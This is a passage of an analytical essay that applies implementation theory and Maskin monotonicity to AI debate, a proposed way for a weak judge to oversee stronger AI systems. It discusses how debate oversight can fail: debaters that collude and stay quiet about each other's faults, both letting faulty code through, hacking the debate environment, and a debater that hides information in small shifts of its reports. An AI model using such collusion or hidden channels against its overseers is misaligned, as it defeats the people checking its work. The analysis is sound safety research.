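# Can a debate protocol secure honest answers whatever the debaters want? Game forms, full implementation and Maskin monotonicity

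## Debate, game forms and what it means to implement an honest answer

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for a person to check. Two systems argue over a question, each attacking the other's claims, and a judge who could not have answered the question alone decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presents debate as the last in a series of methods for supervising progressively harder tasks. The easiest tasks are those a person can demonstrate. Next are tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, a person may look over the finished work and miss a subtle flaw. A second system can point out the flaw, but it may also allege a flaw that isn't there, and the rebuttal may be spurious too. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until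 their disagreement has narrowed to a claim the judge can settle.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many choices with several defensible options each, and some unwritten requirements, for instance that the agent should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would have trouble judging the finished work as a whole. The judgement may also affect more than that one paper. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan in which the judge's decision becomes the debaters' reward, so that the systems learn from it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise treats debate as a source of reward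 labels for a model stronger than its judge.

The usual guarantees about debate assume that the debaters want to win. Irving and his co-authors state in their rules that the game is zero-sum and that each agent maximises its probability of winning. A developer can reward agents for winning, but the trained system may not end up wanting what it was rewarded for. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) starts from the premise that the designer does not know an AI agent's preferences, because they emerge from pretraining and from complicated later adjustments to it. What can the rules of a debate still guarantee if we drop the assumption that debaters want to win? Economists study questions of this form in implementation theory, which concerns the goals a designer can reach by choosing rules for people who know more than the designer does and have aims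 of their own.

### A program, two debaters and two verdicts

Alice, an AI system, has written a program and argues that it is correct. Bob, another AI system, disputes this. Both debaters know whether the program is correct or faulty. The judge does not know, but must accept or reject it.

In implementation theory, "correct" and "faulty" are states. A state covers everything relevant that the debaters know and the judge does not, so a full description would also include what each debater wants and what evidence each holds. The two labels name only the part that determines the right verdict. The social choice function is the target rule that assigns an outcome to each state. Here it assigns "accept" to "correct" and "reject" to "faulty".

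A game form, or mechanism, consists of the messages each player may send and a function *g* that turns every combination of messages into an outcome. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, defined it as "a game without utilities attached to outcomes". An electoral system, for example, fixes how ballots produce a winner but doesn't specify the voters' preferences. Adding the players' payoffs turns the game form into a game. Since payoffs can differ from state to state, a single game form can produce a different game in each state, and players may play it differently in each, as Serrano (2003) points out in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*. In a debate, the outcome includes the verdict and may also include a transfer, which is a fine or bonus that the rules add to whatever a debater gets from the verdict.

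To predict what the debaters will do, most of this theory uses Nash equilibrium: a pair of messages such that neither debater gains by changing its own message while the other's stays fixed. If Alice sends *a* and Bob sends *b* in state *s*, the condition for Alice is

*u*_A(*g*(*a*, *b*), *s*) ≥ *u*_A(*g*(*a*′, *b*), *s*) for every message *a*′ open to her,

and Bob's condition has the same form. Debaters may also randomise over messages, in which case expected payoffs take the place of payoffs. The prediction presumes that both debaters know the state and foresee each other's play correctly. That is a reasonable start for two systems that have read the same short program, and much less so for a program whose fault neither has the computing power to find.

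### Why one good equilibrium is not enough

A game form partially implements the correct verdict if, in every state, at least one equilibrium produces it. Full implementation is much more demanding, since it requires that every state have an equilibrium and that every equilibrium produce the correct verdict. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2021), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, call partial implementation trivial in their setting because a designer can achieve it by fining everyone heavily when they disagree.

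We can apply that to the program. Alice and Bob each announce "correct" or "faulty". If they agree, the judge follows them. If they disagree, the judge rejects the program and fines each of them 2. Whether or not the program works, Alice gets 1 if it is accepted and 0 if it is rejected, while Bob gets 0 if it is accepted and 1 if it is rejected, before any fine. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

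| | Bob: "correct" | Bob: "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: "correct" | accept (1, 0) | reject, both fined (−2, −1) |
| Alice: "faulty" | reject, both fined (−2, −1) | reject (0, 1) |

If the program is faulty and both debaters say so, Alice would fall from 0 to −2 by switching her answer and Bob from 1 to −1, so neither switches. Telling the truth is therefore an equilibrium here, and it is also one for a correct program, which is all that partial implementation requires. But both debaters calling the faulty program "correct" is an equilibrium too, since Alice would fall from 1 to −2 by switching and Bob from 0 to −1. The judge then accepts broken code. In a third equilibrium, Alice says "correct" two times in three and Bob two times in five. The judge then accepts 4 programs in 15, regardless of whether they work, and collects fines in 8 cases out of 15.

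Changing the size of the fine does not help. With any fine above 1, both agreements remain equilibria. With a fine below 1, Bob does better by saying "faulty" whatever Alice says, so the judge rejects every program.

I would not rely on debaters under training to settle on the truthful equilibrium simply because it is the obvious one. Serrano does suggest that truth-telling is a focal point in the mechanisms of implementation theory, and he cites experimental support for the idea that players can learn it.

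Nothing in the table rewards a debater for reading the program, and two debaters who always say "correct" never pay a fine.

Adding debaters does not remove the problem either. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) explain in *Implementation Theory* that with three or more, the designer can ignore a lone dissenter, which makes unanimous truth an equilibrium but leaves many untruthful equilibria beside it. Two debaters are still the harder case. When one of two players departs from the expected play, the designer may be unable to tell which of them did it (Maskin, 2007, *Mechanism Design*), so the rule above has to fine both.

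Full implementation is nonetheless possible in some settings through words alone. In Maskin's example, an authority who does not know the state must choose one fuel for two consumers who do.

| | First consumer's ranking | Second consumer's ranking | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

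Asking the two consumers for the state and tossing a coin when they disagree fails, because the first prefers gas to oil in both states and always answers "state 2", while the second prefers oil to gas in both and always answers "state 1". The coin therefore decides every time. Maskin's alternative has only one equilibrium in each state, and it gives the right outcome. The first consumer chooses top or bottom while the second chooses left or right. Top-left yields oil, top-right coal, bottom-left nuclear power and bottom-right gas. In state 1, the second consumer does better with left whatever the first does, so the first prefers top and the outcome is oil. In state 2, the first consumer does better with bottom whatever the second does, so the second prefers right and the outcome is gas.

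The scheme works because the rankings change with the state. The first consumer, for example, ranks nuclear power last in state 1 and first in state 2. But Alice and Bob's payoff table is the same whether the program is correct or faulty. Maskin's theorem makes precise how much the rankings must change for a rule to be implementable.

### "Whatever the debaters want"

A guarantee can hold regardless of the debaters' payoffs in several senses, and a result about one sense does not necessarily apply to the others.

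"Whatever the debaters want" can mean that the designer does not know the payoffs. In Bergemann and colleagues' framework, the designer has a probability distribution over the types of agent she may face and can ask the agents to report their types. Alice may want her program accepted, or she may want something unrelated to programs. Bergemann and colleagues offer two accounts of an AI system's "preferences". On the literal account, they are the system's rewards, though training makes these opaque. On the other, they are shorthand for coherent choices: if a system chooses consistently enough, an observer can describe it as if it maximised some utility function. The second account requires consistent choices but no view about what goes on inside the system. Their paper leaves robust full implementation to future work.

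"Whatever the debaters want" can also mean that the payoffs do not vary with the truth, which economists call state-independent preferences. The designer may know these payoffs perfectly. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, a lawsuit over defective parts, the plaintiff always prefers a higher penalty and the defendant a lower one, whatever the condition of the parts. Alice is in the defendant's position if she earns 1 from acceptance whether the program is correct or faulty. If both debaters have such preferences, and both can send every message in either state, then a correct program and a faulty one produce the same game with the same equilibria, and no rule can separate them. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012) make the general point that, without evidence, the social choice cannot depend on anything beyond the players' preferences.

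Whether the judge knows a debater's preferences is separate from whether those preferences depend on the state. Suppose Bob will have to run the program next week and wants it accepted only if it works. The judge may not know this, but Bob's preference still reverses depending on whether the program works, and a clever rule might make use of that. Or suppose Alice has a public contract that pays her for each accepted program. Her payoffs are then public, but they carry no information about the program.

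On the most demanding meaning, one game form, fixed in advance, must work for every payoff function in some class. Banerjee and colleagues define implementation this way. For any profile of bounded utility functions, in any state, every equilibrium, including those in which players randomise, must give the target outcome with no transfers paid. The designer then doesn't need to know the debaters' actual payoffs, provided that they lie in the class. The class includes payoffs that don't depend on the truth, so the game form must work for those too.

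It therefore matters which preferences the class excludes. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, the difference between any two outcomes is worth at most one dollar to an agent, and transfers add to its payoff dollar for dollar. This excludes an Alice who would pay any amount to get her program accepted and a Bob who is indifferent to fines. The first exclusion may matter less for AI systems than for people because, as Bergemann and colleagues observe, a designer can scale up an AI agent's rewards at no monetary cost. The second is more troubling because penalties can keep a system honest only if its behaviour responds to them, and that is itself an assumption about its preferences.

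The choice of equilibrium concept also matters. One could require that each debater have a dominant strategy, a message that is best whatever the other does. Gibbard proved that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever the players' utilities. Li and colleagues obtain dominant strategies for honest debaters in their protocol, but they assume that the debaters want to win.

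### An honest verdict and honest statements

Implementation requires the right outcomes, whatever the players say to reach them. Kartik and Tercieux, in *Implementation with Evidence*, describe the classic goal in terms of every Nash equilibrium outcome in every state. Maskin and Sjostrom call their own notion consequentialist, meaning that the structure of a mechanism does not matter as long as its equilibrium outcomes are right. We can swap the labels in the rule with fines above, so that the judge accepts when both debaters say "faulty" and rejects when both say "correct". In one equilibrium of the new rule, Alice and Bob lie about every program and the judge still reaches the right verdict every time.

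Some writers on debate set conditions on the debaters' statements, and others on the judge's verdict. Irving and colleagues hope that in all Nash equilibria both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and Buhl and colleagues require that both debaters be honest in the global equilibrium of the game. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, set a condition on the verdict. They count a debate as truth-promoting if, under every Nash-equilibrium strategy, the answer the judge adopts lies within a chosen distance of the truth. This is close to full implementation. The main difference is that their designer also chooses the debaters' incentives, within a zero-sum game, whereas a game form leaves the payoffs open.

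Which target matters depends on the use. A correct verdict is enough if the only decision is whether to install Alice's program. When debate is used for training, the debaters' statements also matter. Irving and colleagues note that once the systems are trained, one can stop after they have stated their answers and skip the debate. A user who asks Alice about a program then has only her statement to go on, with no judge to undo swapped labels.

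A debater can have room to pursue other aims even when its statements are true and the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that keeps its chance of winning above a set level and uses the remaining slack for a hidden aim. In the protocol they analyse, the debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation, and the judge tolerates small errors. By shifting each report slightly, the debater can convey information about an unrelated fact without affecting the result of the debate. The total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Alice could do something similar with verbal arguments. A correct program usually has many sound arguments in its favour, and she could secure the correct verdict, "accept", with the ones that also give the judge a high opinion of a software library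 she wants to see adopted elsewhere.

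## The zero-sum debate game of 2018

Irving and colleagues set out their debate game in five steps. Both agents see a question. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The fifth step is the assumption that each agent plays to win a zero-sum game. If we count a win as +1 and a loss as −1, the two payoffs add to zero.

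One of the paper's examples is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them resigns because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument rather than covering everything that matters about Alaska and Bali, and an agent that abandons its line, for instance by switching to Hawaii, loses. A single line can be enough because each agent picks its strongest reply, and if Alice's answer survives Bob's best attack, it would have survived the weaker ones too.

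All of this depends on what Irving and his co-authors call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard whether this is true as an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings. They also point out that if only wins and losses count, an agent that expects to lose has reason to gamble, for example by trying to mislead the judge. The judge could instead give Alice any score between −1 and 1 and Bob the negative of it, but this makes the judge's task harder.

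### How much a weak judge can settle

To find out what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Suppose Alice makes a statement *x*, Bob replies with *y*, and *H* outputs 1 if Alice wins. Alice can force a win exactly when there is some *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 whatever *y* Bob chooses. Each further round adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀):

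∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally. Without debaters, the same judge could answer only the questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve directly.

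Counting prime numbers shows how the debaters reduce a large computation to a size the judge can handle. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16. The answer is 6, but Alice says 7. Under the rules, she must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to 7. Bob then picks the half he disputes.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | Her claims for the two halves | Half Bob disputes |
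|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Alice has ended up claiming that 15 is prime. The judge checks this one number, and Alice loses. If her total for a range is false, her count for at least one of its halves must be false too, so Bob can trace the error to a single number. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no winning attack. Doubling the range adds only one round, so counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 rounds, while checking each number separately would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests.

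Irving and colleagues treat a long simulation the same way, with the debaters halving the disputed stretch of time until a single step remains. This works only if the simulation is deterministic. If each step involves chance, Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible even though the final result is very improbable.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since they don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The argument requires Bob to know which half is false. Buhl and colleagues note that a dishonest debater can force a draw in the classic protocols when neither debater can locate the flaw in a long argument. Bob must also want to expose the error. If he disputes the range from 0 to 7 in the first round, where Alice's count of 4 is right, the judge will find nothing wrong and her answer of 7 will stand.

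### The pixel experiment

The 2018 paper includes one small experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues first trained a judge to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. Two debaters then saw the whole image, but the judge did not. The experimenters assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie. Each named a digit, and they took turns revealing one nonzero pixel until the judge had seen four or six. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better.

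A search algorithm, not a trained network, chose both debaters' moves. It tried 10,000 continuations for each move, with full access to the judge, to approximate optimal play. The liar played a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and Irving and colleagues counted the image as a win for the liar if it won any of the nine. In a version that was harder for the honest debater, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess.

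| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest wins, liar uncommitted | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, making the liar commit accounted for most of the gain over the unaided judge, and with six it accounted for just under half. A liar that can adapt its story to the pixels already revealed is much harder to beat, which fits the rule that an agent loses if it switches from Bali to Hawaii. With six pixels and an uncommitted liar, the honest debater won 67.4% of games when it moved first and 81.5% when it moved second.

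In its post about the paper, OpenAI reported that the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. For example, a debater could pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. This was probably because the debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest debater could not show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

The experiment gave some early support to the central claim, but only for one small classifier and debaters that could not fake a pixel. It did not test what happens when debaters want something other than winning, because the search algorithm selected each debater's moves to help that debater win.

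### From the rules to the payoffs

The first four steps of the 2018 protocol specify who may say what and how the judge decides. With a rule for adopting the winner's answer, they would make up a game form. The fifth step adds payoffs, which turn the game form into a game. Later work has also made payoffs part of the protocol. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines success as a correct answer to almost every question in every equilibrium, which is close to full implementation, but its definition of a debate protocol includes zero-sum payoffs.

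We can separate the two in a short debate about Alice's program. Alice says "correct" or "faulty". At the same time, Bob either names a line he says is broken or passes. If Alice says "faulty", the judge rejects the program. If she says "correct" and Bob passes, the judge accepts it. If she says "correct" and Bob names a line, the judge checks that line and rejects the program only if the line is broken. Suppose that the judge can reliably check one line and that Bob knows where any broken line is. The check works as evidence, so the same messages can lead to different verdicts on a correct program and a faulty one. The rule with fines in the previous section had no such check.

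In the 2018 game, acceptance gives Alice +1 and Bob −1, and rejection gives the reverse. Whatever the other player does, Alice can secure acceptance of a correct program by saying it is correct, and Bob can secure rejection of a faulty one by naming the broken line. Every equilibrium therefore gives the right verdict.

### Why all equilibria have the same value

This agreement between equilibria is a general property of zero-sum games, and the proof is short. Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be Alice's expected payoff when she plays *a* and Bob plays *b*, so that Bob's is −*u*(*a*, *b*). Suppose that (*a*, *b*) and (*a*′, *b*′) are both equilibria, possibly with randomised messages. Then

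*u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *u*(*a*′, *b*) ≥ *u*(*a*′, *b*′).

The first inequality holds because Alice cannot gain by leaving the equilibrium (*a*, *b*) for *a*′. The second holds because Bob cannot gain by leaving (*a*′, *b*′) for *b*, so in a zero-sum game his switch cannot lower Alice's payoff. Swapping the two equilibria gives *u*(*a*′, *b*′) ≥ *u*(*a*, *b*), so the two payoffs are equal. This common payoff to the first player is the value of the game.

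*Zero Sum Games* (Rubinstein, 2005) gives a longer proof that also establishes two further results. The first is that each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees the highest payoff that the player can secure whatever the opponent does. The textbook *Game Theory, Alive* proves the same link for randomised strategies: two strategies form an equilibrium exactly when each is optimal in this sense. Rubinstein's second result is that equilibrium strategies are interchangeable: if Alice plays her part of one equilibrium and Bob plays his part of another, the result is again an equilibrium. Neither debater therefore needs to foresee which equilibrium the other has in mind, whereas under the rule with fines each debater's best answer depended on guessing the other's answer.

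If Alice always gets +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, every equilibrium of a game with value *V* has acceptance probability (1 + *V*)/2. So if one equilibrium gives the correct verdict with certainty, they all do. Partial implementation then amounts to full implementation, and the designer needs to find only one such equilibrium in each state.

But the equal-value property does not guarantee that *V* is correct. If the judge is so gullible that Alice can win approval for any program, the value is +1 even for faulty programs, and every equilibrium for those programs gives the wrong verdict. We also can't infer the verdict from the payoff when several verdicts are compatible with the same payoff. In the 2018 protocol, both debaters may give the same answer, and the judge's choice of winner then has no effect on which answer prevails. And if the rules treat the debaters alike, neither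 has an advantage, so the value is 0 on every question and carries no information about the answer.

### When optimal play leads to a wrong answer

Kovařík and Carey built a model in which one can calculate what optimal debaters will say. The world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function *f* of these features, which also lies between 0 and 1. Both debaters know every feature. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing features, *N* apiece. The judge works out the expected value of *f* given the features on show, without allowing for the fact that the debaters selected them. Call this estimate *f̂*. If Alice has answered *a*₁ and Bob *a*₂, Alice's payoff is

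|*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|

and Bob's is the negative of it, so each wants the estimate to land closer to its own answer.

The estimate may depend on who speaks last. Let *l* be its final value when the debater pushing it down speaks last, and *h* its final value when the debater pushing it up speaks last. Kovařík and Carey prove that, if the order is random, the optimal answers are exactly those between *l* and *h*. They all have the same expected payoff, as they must in a zero-sum game, but they can differ greatly.

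If *f* depends on no more than *N* features, either debater alone can reveal them all, so *l* and *h* both equal the truth and debate works. With *N* + 1 relevant features, debate can fail as badly as possible.

Debate can fail when the true side has more to prove. Suppose that Alice's program has 20 modules and is correct only if all of them work. The judge initially gives each module an even chance of working, independently of the others. All 20 work, but each debater can reveal only ten facts. The debater arguing for the program shows that ten modules work, and the opponent reveals ten irrelevant facts. The judge now puts the chance that the remaining ten modules all work at 1 in 1,024. The order of speaking makes no difference, so this probability is the only optimal answer, and two debaters who both know that the program is correct will say that it almost certainly isn't. Kovařík and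 Carey call questions of this type unfair.

Debates can also be unstable. One example is the question of whether an odd number of the first *K* features equal 1, when every feature is either 0 or 1. If the judge considers 0 and 1 equally likely for each feature, the estimate stays at one half until all *K* features have been revealed. Unless a single debater has enough turns to reveal them all, the only optimal answer is one half, which is always wrong by one half. If the judge instead expects nearly all features to be 0, each newly revealed 1 moves the estimate from near 0 to near 1, or back. The last speaker then decides the outcome, and the optimal answers range over almost the whole interval from 0 to 1.

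A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an apparent problem, which sends the estimate to 0 until the honest debater uses a turn to reveal the fact that resolves it. If there are enough such problems, or if they take several turns to resolve, the honest debater runs out of turns.

The model has favourable cases too. If the features are independent pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question, their contributions to the judge's log-odds add up. Each debater shows its strongest evidence, and there is only one equilibrium answer. Its error in log-odds is the difference between the two sides' unpresented evidence. Debate can also come close to the truth early if later features matter less and less. Kovařík and Carey give a version with a worst-case error of at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where *L* limits how sharply *f* can change and each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature.

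They suggest a practical test for trouble: reverse the order of speaking and see whether the payoffs change much. A large gap between *l* and *h* is a bad sign because the worst error is at least half the gap. A small gap is much less informative. In the example with 20 modules, there is no gap, yet the answer is off by 0.999.

These failures occur even though both debaters play perfectly to win. The model also depends on that motive, without testing it, when it restricts debaters to revealing true features. Kovařík and Carey justify the restriction by saying that an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check and punish it, which is sound reasoning if the opponent wants to win.

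### Debaters who don't want to win

The short debate about Alice's program gave the right verdict in every equilibrium when the payoffs were opposed. The table below shows the possible exchanges for a faulty program under three sets of payoffs, with Alice's payoff listed first. The messages and verdicts are the same under all three. The table omits naming a sound line because it has the same effect as passing.

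| Alice | Bob | Verdict | Opposed | Both want "accept" | Bob indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "correct" | names the fault | reject | −1, +1 | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| "correct" | passes | accept | +1, −1 | +1, +1 | +1, 0 |
| "faulty" | names the fault | reject | −1, +1 | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| "faulty" | passes | reject | −1, +1 | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

If both debaters want the program accepted, Alice says "correct", Bob passes, and the judge accepts broken code. Either debater's payoff would fall from +1 to −1 if they did anything else. One truthful equilibrium remains, in which Alice says "faulty" and Bob names the fault, because neither can then change the verdict alone. This equilibrium is unreliable because Alice never does worse by saying "correct" and Bob never does worse by passing, so each has a reason to leave it and none to return. The rules still partially implement the correct verdict,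 but no longer fully.

An indifferent Bob gets 0 whatever he does, so he may pass with any probability *p*. Alice's best reply is to say "correct", and the judge then accepts the faulty program with probability *p*. Every acceptance rate from 0 to 1 is therefore an equilibrium outcome. If finding the broken line takes Bob any effort, he will pass.

When the program is faulty, Alice's preferences matter much less. If Bob wants to win, he will name the fault and get the program rejected, even if Alice is indifferent or has strange aims. When the program is correct, the outcome depends on Alice. She can secure acceptance by saying "correct", but if she is indifferent or wants her own program rejected, she may say "faulty", and the judge will then reject a correct program. In each case it is enough that the debater on the side of the truth wants to win, but the judge doesn't know which debater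 that is, so the protocol has to rely on both wanting to win.

Irving and colleagues propose giving both debaters the same network weights, so that neither is much stronger than the other. If training leaves that network with a preference about the verdict itself, both debaters may well share it.

"AI safety via debate" recognizes that its scheme depends on opposed interests. It considers rewarding both agents when both are honest, but rejects the idea because there is no independent definition of honesty on which to base the reward. The agents could agree on lies that sound consistent. The paper also imagines an agent that hacks the debate environment so that both sides win forever. It argues that the other agent, Bob, could win by reporting the attempt, but Bob would have no reason to report it if he also benefited from the hack.

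Small, well-meant changes to the rewards can have a similar effect. Kovařík and Carey warn of "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me" incentives, which might arise if both agents earn a reward when both answers seem good, or a penalty when the debate is inconclusive. Suppose Bob has an even chance of winning and notices a flaw in Alice's argument that is hard to explain. If he raises it, his probability of winning is 0.45, of losing 0.30, and of an inconclusive debate 0.25. If an inconclusive debate gives both sides 0, raising the flaw lifts his expected payoff from 0 to 0.15. If it gives each side −1, raising the flaw lowers his expected payoff to −0.10, so he keeps quiet.

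Agents that debate repeatedly could also base their behaviour on earlier debates. Irving and colleagues do not worry about this, because in a repeated zero-sum game an agent does at least as well by treating each debate separately. Without opposed payoffs, that argument no longer holds, and Bob can overlook a fault in Alice's program today, expecting her to overlook one in his tomorrow.

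## Debate by words alone and the limit set by Maskin monotonicity

The short debate about Alice's program worked because the judge could look at one line of code and see whether it was broken. Now suppose the judge can check nothing and has only the debaters' words. Every message is then cheap talk, meaning that a debater can send a false message as easily as a true one. Bob can say that line 40 is broken, quote a test he never ran or accuse Alice of lying. Kartik and Tercieux note that almost all the economics literature since Maskin's theorem makes the same assumption, that people can manipulate their information without restraint.

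### Same preferences, same verdict

Take two states, θ and θ′, in which every outcome is worth the same to each debater:

*u*_i(*x*, θ) = *u*_i(*x*, θ′) for every outcome *x* and every debater *i*.

Because the debaters only exchange words, they can send the same messages in both states. The function *g* from messages to outcomes is also the same, since the judge sees only the messages. A combination of messages *m* gives debater *i* the payoff *u*_i(*g*(*m*), θ) in one state and *u*_i(*g*(*m*), θ′) in the other, and these are equal. The two states therefore produce the same game, so any solution concept that depends only on the game, such as Nash equilibrium or dominant strategies, must predict the same set of outcomes in both. If every predicted outcome is correct in both states, the correct verdict must be the same in both.

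So if the debaters' preferences never depend on whether the program works, a debate by words alone can fully implement only a constant answer, either accepting every program or rejecting every program. Longer debates don't help, because a strategy in a debate with many turns is still a plan for what to say after every possible exchange, and the same plans lead to the same verdicts whether or not the program works.

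Giving the debaters opposed payoffs doesn't help either. Without the judge's check, correct and faulty programs give the same zero-sum game, which has only one value, so the judge accepts both with the same probability.

The debaters may still behave differently in the two states, as they could under the rule that fined Alice and Bob for disagreeing. The proof therefore rules out full implementation but not partial implementation.

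If the judge can only accept, reject or toss a weighted coin, the proof doesn't require exactly equal payoffs. Only the direction of a debater's preference matters, because a debater who prefers acceptance wants it to be as likely as possible, whether it is worth 1 or 1,000 to them. The general requirement, which Maskin and Sjostrom call ordinality, is that the social choice rule must treat two states alike if everyone ranks the outcomes the same way in both.

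### Maskin's condition and why it is necessary

Not every difference in rankings between the states is enough. Maskin shows this by changing the rankings in his example of the authority that chooses one fuel for two consumers.

| | First consumer's ranking | Second consumer's ranking | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2 | gas, oil, nuclear, coal | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | nuclear |

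The first consumer ranks nuclear power below coal in state 1 and above it in state 2, so the rule passes the test of ordinality. But from state 1 to state 2, oil does not fall relative to any other option in either consumer's ranking. Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium that gives oil in state 1. In state 2, the second consumer has no reason to deviate because their ranking is unchanged. The first consumer would deviate only to get gas, and would have done so in state 1 as well. Oil is therefore still an equilibrium outcome in state 2, where it is the wrong choice.

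To state the general condition, let *L*_i(*a*, θ) be the set of outcomes that player *i* likes no better than *a* in state θ. A social choice function *f* is Maskin monotonic if, for all states θ and θ′,

*f*(θ) = *a* and *L*_i(*a*, θ) ⊆ *L*_i(*a*, θ′) for every player *i* together imply *f*(θ′) = *a*.

Maskin monotonicity requires an outcome that is right in one state to stay right in any other state where it has not fallen in anybody's ranking. Maskin proved that a mechanism can fully implement a social choice function in Nash equilibrium only if the function satisfies this condition.

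The proof generalises the argument about oil. Suppose that a mechanism *g* implements *f* and that *f*(θ) = *a*. Then some combination of messages *m* is an equilibrium in θ with *g*(*m*) = *a*. Player *i* can reach some set of outcomes by changing only their own message. They like none of these better than *a* in θ, because *m* is an equilibrium, so the set lies inside *L*_i(*a*, θ). If *L*_i(*a*, θ) ⊆ *L*_i(*a*, θ′), the set also lies inside *L*_i(*a*, θ′), and player *i* gains nothing by changing their message in θ′. If the inclusion holds for every player, *m* is an equilibrium in θ′ too. Every equilibrium outcome in θ′ must equal *f*(θ′), so *f*(θ′) = *a*.

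*Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) interprets the condition in terms of a whistle-blower. If the right outcome changes between θ and θ′, some player *i* must like another outcome *x* no better than *f*(θ) in state θ, but strictly better in state θ′. Suppose the true state is θ′ but everyone behaves as if it were θ. Player *i* can object and ask for *x*. The designer has reason to take the objection seriously, because player *i* would gain nothing from it if the state were θ.

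The theorem assumes Nash equilibrium, payoffs that depend only on the outcome, and exact implementation. Sequential rules, slight preferences for honesty, and approximate implementation each relax one of these assumptions.

### Monotonicity with two verdicts

Let the program be correct in θ and faulty in θ′, so that *f*(θ) = accept and *f*(θ′) = reject. Each verdict has only one alternative, which makes the condition easy to write out. Since "accept" is no longer right in θ′, it must have fallen in the ranking of some debater *i*:

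*u*_i(accept, θ) ≥ *u*_i(reject, θ) and *u*_i(reject, θ′) > *u*_i(accept, θ′).

Going from θ′ to θ, "reject" must have fallen in the ranking of some debater *j*:

*u*_j(reject, θ′) ≥ *u*_j(accept, θ′) and *u*_j(accept, θ) > *u*_j(reject, θ).

So in each direction, some debater's ranking must move towards the truth. If nobody is ever indifferent between the verdicts, a single debater who wants the correct program accepted and the faulty one rejected meets both requirements. If debaters can be indifferent, two of them can meet one requirement each. For example, Bob might want faulty programs rejected and not care what happens to correct ones, while Alice wants correct programs accepted and doesn't care what happens to faulty ones.

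Letting the judge randomise doesn't weaken these requirements, because a debater who prefers acceptance to rejection also prefers acceptance to any lottery between the two. For the same reason, the requirements still apply if the debaters randomise over their messages.

A debater's preferences can depend on the truth and still be useless to the judge if they change in the wrong direction. Suppose Alice is a saboteur who wants faulty programs accepted and correct ones rejected, while Bob always wants acceptance. A judge who could see what Alice wants could do the opposite and be right, but the judge learns only what she chooses to say. When we go from a correct program to a faulty one, "accept" rises in Alice's ranking and keeps its place in Bob's, so a Maskin monotonic rule that accepts the correct program must also accept the faulty one.

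With transfers, a change in the strength of a preference can be enough. Suppose that Alice always wants acceptance, but it is worth 3 to her if the program is correct and only 1 if it is faulty, because she will have to repair the damage. She then prefers "reject, and Alice receives 2" to a plain acceptance only if the program is faulty, and she prefers "accept, and Alice pays 2" to a plain rejection only if it is correct. These two offers satisfy both requirements even though she prefers acceptance in both cases. If acceptance were worth 1 for a correct program and 3 for a faulty one, no such offers would exist.

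### Two debaters, one of them partisan

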